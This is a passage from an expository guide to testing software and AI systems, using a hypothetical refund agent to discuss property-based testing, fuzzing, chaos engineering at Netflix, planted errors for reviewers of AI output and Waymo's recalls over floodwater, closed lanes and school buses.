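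For the refund agent, the events might be a delivery, a partial refund, a cancelled order and a change of address. Each test in these sets uses every event once, so the tests would miss a fault that appears only when a customer cancels twice. They also don't vary the time between events, which was what mattered for the Patriot.

### Property-based testing

All these tests need a right answer to compare with. Working out 80 answers by hand is tedious, and a tester who writes a second program to do it may repeat the first programmer's mistake. The tester can instead state something that must be true of every answer.

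In property-based testing, the tester writes down such a rule, called a property, and a computer generates inputs that might violate it. For the refund agent, one property is that total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid. The computer generates orders and series of partial refunds, and checks the total after each refund. When it finds a violation, it looks for a simpler one. A failing series of 14 refunds might shrink to two refunds of one cent each on a one-cent order, which makes the fault much easier to find.

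One property is rarely enough, since an agent that refused every request would satisfy this one. The tester could add a second property, that the agent pays every request that meets all three conditions. The wrong comparison at $500 violates that property, but random inputs are unlikely to show it. Hypothesis, a widely used tool for Python, tries 100 inputs by default (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026, *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*). If the amounts are spread evenly over every cent from $0 to $1,000, the chance that any of the 100 is exactly $500 is about 0.1%. The tester should therefore make the generator choose values at the known limits much more often.

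### Fuzzing

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes, hangs and memory errors. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and alter it further to get deeper into the program. For the refund agent, the property to test is that no request may crash it, whether the amount is blank, has 10,000 digits or contains an emoji.

Fuzzing can run for months without anyone supplying right answers, because a crash is easy to recognise. According to *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, has reported more than 50,000 bugs. But a fuzzer would miss the fault at $500, because handing a valid request to staff is not a crash.

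### Metamorphic testing

Sometimes nobody knows the correct output for a test, as with the refund of 480 euros while the shop has no exchange rate. Metamorphic testing, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998, compares a program's outputs for related inputs. For example, squaring a number and squaring its negative must give the same result, so a tester can compare the two outputs without knowing the correct one.

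If the agent approves a refund of 480 euros, it must also approve one of 470 euros when everything else is the same. This holds at any exchange rate. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that one such relation can serve as the oracle for millions of generated tests. However, a consistent mistake will pass these tests. If the agent inverts the exchange rate, it will still approve 470 euros whenever it approves 480.

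### Tests written by AI models

Finding good properties takes time and knowledge of the program, which is one reason many programmers don't use them. AI models can now read a program's code and manuals, propose properties and write the tests.

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that tested 100 Python packages and produced 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 of the reports and judged that 56% described real bugs, but that only 32% were worth reporting to the developers. Of the 21 reports that the model ranked highest, 18 described real bugs. One bug was in NumPy, a popular numerical library, where a function that should never return negative numbers sometimes did.

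The model cost $5.56 per report, which the researchers convert to about $10 per real bug. That figure is a little low as an average, because they drew the 50 reports from the best-ranked 80%. It also leaves out the time people spend checking reports. If a developer earning $60 an hour spends half an hour on each report, checking adds about $54 per real bug. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, whose model they used.

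A year later, Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with a newer model on ten programs that included databases, compilers and a job scheduler. Writing the tests cost about $2.20 per feature. Of the 180 bug reports they filed, developers had confirmed 109 by publication, including 65 that nobody else had reported, and had rejected only three. Those figures overstate the agent's accuracy, because a second AI agent had filtered the failures and the researchers had read every report before sending it. In a sample of 30 unfiltered failures that they examined, only nine were real bugs.

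Only 24 of the 180 reported bugs were crashes or hangs. The rest produced wrong results, which a fuzzer would usually miss. Several occurred at simple limits. In the database ArangoDB, a function for replacing text returned "null" instead of an empty string when given an empty string. The job scheduler cronie listed a job for midnight on a Monday, although its schedule named only Sundays, Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays.

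One test used a limit to find out how cronie had read a line of its configuration file. Cronie doesn't report whether it has read a line as a setting or as a job, but it accepts at most 1,000 settings. The AI agent wrote a file with 1,000 settings and put the line in question after them. If cronie gave an error, it had read the line as the 1,001st setting.

Fuzzers built for a particular kind of program still found bugs that the agent missed. On two compilers, the fuzzer MetaMut found 23 crashes and the agent found four, with none in common. The agent's tests covered only 30 features of each compiler and were not designed to find crashes, so these counts are better evidence for using both methods than for ranking them. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) proposes combining them by having a model add metamorphic relations to existing fuzzing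 programs, so that these programs can also detect wrong results.

AI models can also run the fuzzing. A fuzzer needs a harness, a small program that passes its inputs to the code under test, and a faulty harness causes crashes unrelated to that code. In a comparison by Lyu and colleagues, between 94% and 99.7% of the bugs reported by three earlier AI-based systems were false alarms. Their own system reduced the false alarm rate to 20% by examining the program's state at each crash. It found 102 real bugs among 128 candidates in 20 libraries, at a model cost of $3.17 per library. The most common type of bug was integer overflow, the kind of error that destroyed Ariane 5.

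These systems are far from finding everything. In *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026), the best model crashed the software in 60 of 77 challenges, but scored only 196 of 579 points for finding as many different crashes as possible.

The largest practical result comes from the web browser Firefox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that one AI model found 271 security bugs that the company fixed in a single release. Fuzzers had missed one of them for years. A cell in a web table can span several rows, and a span of zero has a special meaning. That value got past the check that kept spans small, so a table with more than 65,535 rows overflowed a 16-bit field. To find the bug, a fuzzer would have had to produce both the zero and the enormous table, while a model that reads the code can work out from the field's size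 what would overflow it.

Mozilla had tried older models on the same task and given up on using them widely because of false alarms. The new system used better models and had to write and run a test case that demonstrated each bug. The test case removes most of the guesswork about whether a bug is real, but someone still has to fix it, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. For AI bug reports without such a demonstration, *AnyPoC* (2026) argues that human checking is the bottleneck, because more computing produces more false reports along with the real ones.

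### The parameter nobody listed

These methods vary only what the tester or the AI model has thought of. A tester could run all 80 combinations and a million random requests without finding the payment provider's 48-hour limit, because every test finishes in a second.

AI models reduce the problem when the limit is visible in the code, as it was in Firefox, but they help less when it is unwritten or exists only in another company's system. In Naziri and colleagues' study, 78% of the tests checked something stated in the program's documentation. Lyu's team had to withdraw three reports because the developers considered the behaviour normal under rules they had never written down. One report was about a video library that ran out of memory on an enormous picture. The developers knew the format allowed pictures of that size.

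Hazard analysis is a systematic way to look for such conditions before they cause harm. In one method, which chemical engineers developed for their plants, analysts apply a fixed list of words, such as "none", "more", "less", "late" and "reverse", to each flow in a system. One flow in the shop is the approval that goes from staff to the payment provider. For "none", testers would ask what the customer sees if the approval never arrives, and for "more", what happens if it arrives twice. For "late", they would ask how late it can be, and a call to the provider would reveal the 48-hour limit. The method works best with people who know different parts of the system, since testers cannot be expected to know the provider's contract.

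A team can also start from a harm and work backwards. If the harm is that a customer never gets the money, the team lists everything that could cause it, such as a closed bank account or a weekend with too few staff.

Past incidents, including other people's, supply conditions that a team might not imagine. The Patriot's failure is a reason to run the agent for weeks without a restart. Cloudflare's failure is a reason to test with a database that returns every earlier refund twice, which would make a customer's second refund look like the third. After Microsoft's outage, a tester should also try the newest and fastest server. Each condition adds a parameter to the list, but by the formula for combinations, an extra parameter requires few extra tests.

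Testers can turn an incident into a test only if the report records the conditions in which it happened. About two thirds of the medical recall reports were too vague for that. The shop should therefore save the full request, the time, the software version and the state of the other services whenever the agent goes wrong.

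## Stress tests, deliberate faults and drills

A tester can check every combination of amount, age and history and still not know what the refund shop does when a thousand customers write in at once or the payment provider takes a minute to respond. Finding out requires testing the whole running system, including its staff.

### Load: where it breaks, and whether it recovers

A load stress test raises traffic until something fails. The tester starts at the normal level and increases it in steps, for example by 10% every ten minutes, so that queues have time to build. At each step the tester records how many requests succeed, how long the slowest 1% take, and how much memory and processor time the servers use. The average response time is less useful, because it can look normal while a few requests are already stuck.

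The step at which requests begin to fail is the system's real limit. How it fails also matters, because a server that rejects excess requests and serves the rest is much safer than one that crashes. The tester then returns traffic to normal and keeps measuring. If the system stays overloaded, retries or another feedback loop may be sustaining a metastable failure, which a test that ended at the first crash would miss. The test ends when the system has recovered, or when engineers have had to restart it and know how long that takes with customers still waiting.

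The tester should repeat the run with part of the capacity switched off and on every type of hardware in service. A tester would have had to combine both conditions with the Teams traffic to expose the defect in Microsoft's gateway.

In the refund shop, the staff may be overloaded before the software is. Suppose the shop gets 100 requests on an ordinary day and the agent passes 20 to the staff, who can decide 30 a day. After a holiday, requests triple and the staff get 60 a day. Their backlog grows by 30 cases a day, which is a full day's work. After two days, a new case has to wait 48 hours, and the payment provider starts to cancel refunds. The agent could decide all 300 requests in minutes, so a load test of the software alone would pass.

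### Endurance: running past the longest uptime

An endurance test runs a system at ordinary load for longer than it should ever run in use. The tester looks for anything that keeps growing, such as memory use, open connections or the error in the system's clock. This growth can reveal a fault long before a failure, and the tester can extend the trend to estimate when the system will fail, as the Army could have done with the Patriot's drift. If every measurement is still level after the longest expected uptime, the tester can stop.

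It is easy to underestimate how long a service will run without a restart. A service that gets a new version every week also restarts every week, so a leak of 4% of its memory per day never takes more than 28%. But if the company pauses releases over the holidays, the service runs out of memory 25 days after its last restart.

Some limits take too long to reach in a test, so the tester starts close to them. Daniels and Tudor's program has a counter that can go no higher than 65,535, and the program will fail within minutes if the tester first sets the counter to 65,500.

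### Slow, partial, duplicate and lost replies

Fault injection means making a component fail on purpose to see how the rest of the system responds. The simplest version is to switch the component off, but a service that returns bad replies can do more damage than one that returns none. The refund shop could put a small program between the agent and a test version of the payment provider that interferes with the provider's replies.

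| Injected fault | What should happen | Defect the test could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The reply takes 30 seconds instead of one | The agent goes on deciding other requests | Waiting requests use up all the connections |
| Half of the reply is missing | The agent treats the payment as unconfirmed | The agent records the refund as paid |
| The same reply arrives twice | The records show one refund | The customer's next refund counts as the third |
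| The provider pays, but its reply is lost | The agent asks whether the payment went through before trying again | The customer gets the money twice |

Before ending each run, the tester restores normal replies and compares the shop's records with the provider's. Without that comparison, a double payment could go unnoticed, because neither system reports an error.

### Chaos engineering at Netflix

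Netflix deliberately injects faults into its live service. It began with Chaos Monkey, which shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) reports that Netflix's engineers now routinely design their services to survive the loss of a server. About once a month, the company also simulates the loss of an entire region of Amazon's cloud, where its servers run.

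This kind of experiment on a live system is called chaos engineering. The experiments are tightly controlled. Engineers first choose a measure of the system's normal operation, which at Netflix is the number of videos that customers start per second. It follows a predictable daily pattern and falls if people cannot watch. Processor load would be a worse choice, because it can rise without customers noticing. The engineers then state a hypothesis, usually that a particular fault will not move the measure from its normal pattern, and try to disprove it.

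In *Automating chaos experiments in production*, Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019) describe how Netflix's platform, ChAP, does this. Their example is the bookmarks service, which records where a viewer stopped watching. The hypothesis is that people can still watch videos when the service fails, even if they have to find their place again. ChAP randomly assigns 1% of users to an experimental group and another 1% to a control group, and gives each group its own small set of servers. It then makes every call to the bookmarks service fail for the experimental group. If the two groups start about the same number of videos, the result is consistent with the hypothesis.

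ChAP also stops an experiment if the experimental group does much worse. Netflix's usual measurements are about five minutes old, so ChAP checks for this with a faster feed that counts successful and failed starts every second. Experiments run only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., when engineers are at work. Together they may affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region, and none may run while Netflix is moving traffic out of a region that is having problems.

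### What the experiments found and what they miss

ChAP generates many of its experiments automatically. In these, it makes a call fail or delays it to just under or just over the timeout. The two delays are boundary-value tests, with the timeout in place of the $500 limit. The automatic experiments revealed several wrongly set timeouts, as well as services that mattered more to the business than their owners had intended.

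In one experiment, ChAP added about 900 milliseconds to a call. Netflix puts such calls in a wrapper that by default has ten threads and so can run at most ten calls at once. If each call takes 900 milliseconds, the wrapper can finish only about 11 per second. In the experiment all the threads were soon busy, and for a while the wrapper gave every request a standard substitute answer without trying the call. The timeout was far longer than the service normally needed, so the fix was to shorten it.

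These examples come from the people who built the platform, who don't report how many faults it found or whether Netflix had fewer outages afterwards. The experiments clearly can find real defects, but how many outages they prevent is unknown.

They also miss some faults. ChAP could inject only one kind of error at each point. In one experiment the system coped well when a service returned errors, but the test had not covered the kind of incident Netflix later described, in which none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other services use to find them. A fault that affects only one brand of television may also go unnoticed, because too few customers own that brand to change the total.

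Small experiments can miss small effects, even widespread ones. An example in *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (2017) uses 0.3% of traffic for 30 minutes, split between a control group and an experimental group. Suppose each group tries to start 10,000 videos and 1% of attempts normally fail. Each group will have about 100 failures, give or take 20 by chance. A fault that raised the failure rate to 1.1% would add only about ten failures, too few to distinguish from chance variation.

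ChAP also skips automatic experiments that it classifies as unsafe, such as those on a call that has no fallback. This protects customers, but engineers have to test some of the most dangerous failures another way. An experiment on 1% of users puts little extra load on the other servers, so it won't reveal a cascading failure.

A different live test might have exposed Microsoft's defect. In 2019 Netflix was extending ChAP to load tests, which can send a growing share of real requests to a few servers until they slow down. On Microsoft's gateway, such a test would have used the real mix of traffic. If the few servers had included new ones, it could have shown that the new ones had a lower limit while most users were on other machines.

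When Netflix teams had to design their own ChAP experiments, few used the tool regularly, which is one reason the company automated the experiments. *ChaosEater* (2025) gives the whole job to AI models. It instructs a model to choose a measurable normal level, starting with the component most likely to have problems. One example limits the experiment to a minute, which is long enough to test the loss of a server but much too short to find a memory leak.

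### Should anyone do this in production?

Basiri, Behnam and colleagues want experiments to run in production even where a company can copy its whole system for testing, because simulated customers never behave quite like real ones. Microsoft's labs are an example of this problem. But *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of chaos engineering, found fewer sources on the principle of running experiments in production than on defining the normal level.

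The argument for experimenting in production depends on how much harm a failed experiment can do. A viewer whose film doesn't start can try again. An abort rule protects people only if harm builds up slowly enough for a person or program to stop it. If the first failure can crash an aeroplane or give a patient the wrong dose, aborting comes too late. Even at Netflix the rule is imperfect, because a single faulty device can produce a burst of errors. The engineers had to raise the error threshold substantially to avoid needless stops, and the higher threshold also lets a real problem go further.

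For safety-critical systems, it is better to test real equipment in simulated surroundings, as in the turntable test that could have exposed Ariane 5's fault on the ground. The refund shop can also test without involving customers, by replaying copies of old orders against the provider's test system. It can then use a small staged release to confirm that real traffic behaves the same way.

### A legal minimum: twice the six-month peak

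Some stress tests are compulsory. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers investment firms that use algorithms to trade. In its original wording, Article 10 requires each firm to test, as part of a yearly self-assessment, whether its trading systems can withstand more orders or market stress. One test must use twice the highest number of messages the firm sent and received in the previous six months, and another must use twice its highest trading volume in that period. Unlike Netflix's tests, these must not affect the production environment.

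The firm has to test its trading software and its controls, including the "kill" function, which cancels all its outstanding orders in an emergency. Knight Capital's router sent orders uncontrollably for 45 minutes, so it makes sense to check that a firm can stop its algorithms when they are sending far more orders than usual. The UK kept the article in its own law when it left the EU. Either version may change, so a firm should work from the current consolidated text.

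A fixed multiple is easy to check, but the clause doesn't say whether to count messages per day or per second. A firm that sent 10 million messages on its busiest eight-hour day could run the test with 20 million spread evenly over eight hours and never exceed about 700 per second, even if it had sent 5,000 in its busiest second. The test is also too easy if the previous six months were calm. If the refund shop followed this rule in November, it would leave out the previous December, its busiest month.

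Passing a test at twice the peak also doesn't show where the system would break. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) describes something closer to a true stress test for trading venues such as stock exchanges. According to the text published by Better Regulation, a venue starts at its highest message count of the past five years and looks for the scenarios in which its system fails.

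### Planted threats at airports

People who watch for rare failures need tests too, and airports have run them for years. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. Many countries require it, and under EU rules, screeners who miss too many of these images must have more training.

Planted targets may also help people find real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which students searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. Each target was in 10% of the ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that always contained a target, the students found 75.6% of the ordinary targets in one experiment, up from 68.0%. False alarms stayed rare. But if all the planted targets were of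 one kind, detection of the other kind didn't improve. Eye tracking showed that students tended to look first at shapes that resembled the kind they had seen most often, which may explain the lack of improvement.

Other studies found a less favourable trade-off. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared planting targets with having two people read each image. Real targets were in 4% of images, and planted ones raised the total to 44%. With blurred spots that imitated tumours, participants found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets was about the same. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by another team to improve searches for rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback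 helped, and these also increased false alarms.

The difference may come from the task. A T is easy to confirm once someone has seen it, but a blurred spot stays ambiguous, so a lower threshold produces both more correct detections and more false alarms. Lowering the threshold can still be worthwhile if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

Screeners may also learn to recognise the test. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at a European airport to judge 600 of its test images. They found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images of loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those of a bag.

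Screeners at that airport caught 88% of planted threats. If they had recognised all of the unrealistic images, which made up 34% of the total, as tests, they would have caught only about 82% of the realistic ones ((88 − 34) / 66). This is a worst case, because screeners can also miss badly made images. But screeners who look for signs of a test may also stop looking properly for weapons.

Evidence from working airports is limited. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not, but performance data from US checkpoints are secret.

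### Surprises in the flight simulator

Pilots practise engine failures and stalls in simulators, where a mistake harms nobody. The instructor can measure how long they take to recognise the problem, whether they choose the right action and how far the aeroplane strays from its course. But pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong. When the copilots of Air France 447 practised stalls in training, they knew the warning was coming.

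*Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* points out that training can't cover every emergency. It cites the 2009 crash of Colgan Air flight 3407, in which the crew responded to a stall by pulling the nose up, overriding the automatic system meant to prevent this.

Surprise is also hard to produce on demand. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* used rare or puzzling events to surprise pilots and sudden, loud or threatening ones to startle them. The researchers included extra surprise scenarios because they doubted they could surprise enough pilots. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* recommends varied, unpredictable scenarios so that unexpected events become less frightening. This recommendation is a reasonable inference from studies of startle, but it is not based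 on a measured fall in accidents.

### Planting errors in AI output

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the same method for people who supervise AI agents, and a few studies have tried it on reviewers of AI output. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experienced teachers rated 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, then saw an AI system's scores and said how far they agreed. The researchers had changed some of these scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the teachers to verify the scores but not that any had been changed.

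The teachers disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the correct scores. They caught 55% of the errors of four points, but only 29% of those of two points. Reviewers probably do worse at work than in this analysis, where about a quarter of the scores were wrong and the teachers had formed their own opinion of each video before they saw the AI's score.

Reviewers can do much worse without an independent first opinion. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

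These studies measure how many planted errors people catch, but not whether regular planting helps them catch real ones. The closest evidence comes from people who label images to train AI. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on a labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. The platform also showed workers images with known answers and told them whether they had been right. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the known images from 20% to 50%, workers missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. Some of the researchers work for the company that runs the platform.

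Adding more reviewers is not a reliable alternative. In laboratory data that Epping and colleagues analysed, only 10% of cells were cancerous, and individuals missed 51% of the cancerous cells. Majority votes among seven people missed even more, because most voters made the same mistake.

A reviewer's belief about the error rate can matter as much as skill. Lijo (2026) tested this in *Counting the Bandages* with an AI model as the reviewer. When Lijo told the model that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. It let none through when it had the true rate. The result may not carry over to people, but planting errors is one way to keep people from concluding that errors never happen.

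For the refund shop, a planted error could be a real past request with one detail changed, such as a purchase date moved back to day 31. The payment system must block the payment even if the employee approves it. If the employee reviews 200 proposals a day and the agent gets one in 1,000 wrong, a real error comes up about once a working week. Planting ten errors a day would make errors about 50 times as common and give the shop 50 results a week. That is enough to estimate the employee's detection rate to within about 11 percentage points if it is near 80%. Collecting 50 results from real errors would take about a year.

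The shop should plant every kind of error it can think of, including wrong exchange rates and duplicate refunds, since practice with one kind may not help with another. It should also count how many good refunds the employee rejects, and plant fewer errors if that number rises too much. To check whether staff can recognize planted errors, it can mix them with real past errors and ask which are which. If staff do better than chance, the planted errors need to look more realistic.

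Noticing an error is only useful if the reviewer can act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a hiring example in which the person assessing an applicant may ignore the AI's evaluation, and those who oversee the whole system may switch it off. The shop can test both powers by planting the same error in several proposals and timing how long the staff take to stop the agent and decide refunds by hand.

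## Self-driving cars and AI models, whose limits nobody wrote down

The refund shop can plant an error at day 31 because its rule says 30 days. Suppose the shop replaces the agent's code with a language model and gives it the same rule in plain English. The written limit is still $500, but the model's behaviour may also change elsewhere, such as when a customer who wants $600 describes a family emergency. No line of code contains this second limit, so a tester can't look it up and test either side of it.

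Training a learned system adjusts millions or billions of numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. The point at which the system switches from one decision to another depends on all those numbers together, so its makers have to search for that point, even though they can state where it should be.

Finding where a car's behaviour switches along a single condition is easy if it switches only once. Suppose a simulated car drives through 10 cm of standing water and stops for 30 cm. The tester tries 20 cm, then keeps halving the remaining gap, and after five tests knows the switching point to within about 6 mm. But a learned system might stop for 20 cm, drive on at 25 cm and stop again at 30 cm, perhaps because the deeper pool reflects the sky differently. The switching point can also move with speed, light and rain, and each retraining can shift it again.

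### Floodwater the car had detected

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept the car into a creek. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because on faster roads they "may slow but not stop" for such water.

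The filing doesn't explain why the car kept driving. The Next Web attributed it to a decision system with no hard-stop condition for water. If so, the car would have passed a test of whether it could detect a flood.

Waymo first responded, on the same day, by narrowing the operational design domain. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood while it worked on a final remedy. These restrictions reduce how often a car meets deep water, but they don't change what the car does there, and they work only if Waymo expects the flood.

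A month later, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood alert, as The Next Web reported, and another empty car got stuck. Waymo halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. San Antonio, where the first car went into the creek, had been without service since April.

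One Atlanta passenger told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that her taxi entered water three times. The first time, it drove into a flooded church car park while trying to pull over for safety. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about floods not caused by weather, such as those from a burst water main, which a weather control would not predict.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also kept driving into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. The first two rows of the table come from Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The later counts come from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and the date of the November restriction comes from Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

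| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars responded to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Restricted freeway driving again, changed the software and began to resume on 25 June |
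| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Narrowed its operating conditions on 6 November to avoid closures |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered lanes marked off by cones | Stopped freeway driving across the country after California banned it |

In May, the cars had either failed to recognise the work zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. These causes need different tests, because a car that recognises every cone may still move into a closed lane if it gives priority to avoiding a slow lorry ahead. The June update therefore changed both recognition and priorities, and made cars slow down when they might be in a work zone.

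California's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed its ban on 11 November. It noted that the new incidents had come after these corrections and despite an earlier restriction, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents. It filed a second recall, covering 4,488 cars, but had not finished a remedy. Public accounts do not establish whether the June fix failed or the cars had reached a different limit.

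On the same day, Waymo filed another recall, which concerned people directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that a car had followed an officer's directions, then had a collision after something blocked its view of the officer. Testers could have missed this if they checked only whether the car understood hand signals, and not how it behaved once it could no longer see the person giving them.

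### School buses, and how to tell whether a fix worked

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove off too early. According to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a feature meant to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles had caused no such trouble until a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified the stopped car as blocking the bus, and the car moved. As at Cloudflare, a change in one part of the system caused an unchanged part to exceed its limit.

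Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. By 1 December, Austin's school district had reported a 20th citation and said the problem had continued after the fix (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025)). On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

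At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. Even perfect testing of the November software could not have exposed this problem, because the wrong answer came from a person.

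A team verifying a fix should therefore start by reproducing the failure on the old version. If the old version passes, the test doesn't contain whatever caused the failure, and a pass on the new version doesn't show that the fix works. The team should then vary the conditions around the original incident and rerun its older tests, since the fix may have moved other limits. After release, it should count every car that passes a bus, whatever the cause. Counting only failures of the repaired feature would have left out the January incident.

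The 3/p rule shows how long that count has to continue. Waymo identified 12 citations from the defect in the 51 days from 25 September to 14 November 2025, or about 0.24 per day. If that was the true rate, about 13 days without a citation would give 95% confidence that the rate had fallen, and about 128 would give the same confidence that it had fallen by at least 90%. The days have to fall during the school term, with a fleet of similar size on similar roads.

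Waymo said in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March. At the earlier rate, it would have received more than 30 over the roughly 140 school days from April to early November. Something probably improved, but the November 2025 fix alone can't explain it, because violations continued into the winter. Citations are an imperfect measure, because somebody has to record the violation and report it.

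### Scenario tests over an operational design domain

Waymo's good overall crash record gives little warning of problems like these. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that the company's crash rate per mile was still falling, but a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything doesn't add to that rate. Testers look for such behaviour before release by building scenarios from the operational design domain.

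Testers start with a general description, such as "the car approaches a flooded lane". Next they list what can vary and its range: speed from 25 to 45 mph, water from 5 to 60 cm deep, light from day to night, and whether the vehicle in front stops or drives through. A concrete scenario fixes every value, for example 40 mph, 30 cm, dusk and a lorry that drives through. Five parameters with four values each give 1,024 scenarios. A simulator can run them all, and the testers can repeat a small selection on a test track.

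Testers also need an oracle, a rule for deciding whether the car behaved correctly. A car that stops for every puddle would block traffic, so somebody has to decide how much water is too much. Recording only a pass or fail discards useful information. If the testers also record how far from the water the car stopped, they may see the distance shrink from 20 metres to two as daylight fades. They can then add scenarios in fading light before the car has failed any test.

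### Importance sampling

Scenario tests show which conditions cause failures, but not how often those failures would happen in use. Suppose that one trip in 100,000 includes a flooded high-speed road, and that the car drives into the water 20% of the time. The car fails on two trips in a million. If floods are as rare in simulation as in real life, a thousand simulated trips have only about a 1% chance of including one.

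In importance sampling, the tester makes the rare condition common and corrects for this afterwards:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum over failed trips of (p / q)

Here N is the number of simulated trips, p is the probability of the trip's conditions in real use, and q is their probability in the test. The tester puts a flood into half of the 1,000 trips. Each flooded trip has the weight 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. If the car drives into the water on 100 of them, the estimate is

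(1/1,000) × 100 × 0.00002 = 0.000002

or two failures per million trips, with a standard error of about 10%. Ordinary random trips would have to produce about 100 failures to be as precise, which would take some 50 million trips.

The correction can also make the estimate very unreliable. Suppose the car also fails on one dry trip. Dry conditions are twice as common in real use as in the test, so that failure has a weight of about 2 and adds 0.002 to the estimate, a thousand times as much as the 100 flood failures combined. The estimate now depends almost entirely on one trip, so the tester needs many more dry trips. The method saves work only if the tester has correctly guessed where the failures are. A condition that the test never generates, such as police slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, adds nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is.

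The weights also have to reflect how often each condition really occurs. If floods are ten times as common as the tester assumed, so are the failures they cause, and more simulation won't reveal the mistake.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing lets a program search for the dangerous conditions. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for a system that keeps aircraft from colliding, and researchers later applied it to self-driving cars. It works like this:

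1. The tester defines a failure, such as entering deep water, and a set of disturbances with their probabilities, such as sensor noise or a sudden move by another car.
2. A search program runs a simulated trip and chooses a disturbance at every step.
3. The program scores the trip by adding the logarithms of the probabilities of its disturbances. A trip without a failure gets a large penalty, which is smaller if the car came close to failing.
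4. A learning algorithm uses the score to choose better disturbances, and the search repeats.

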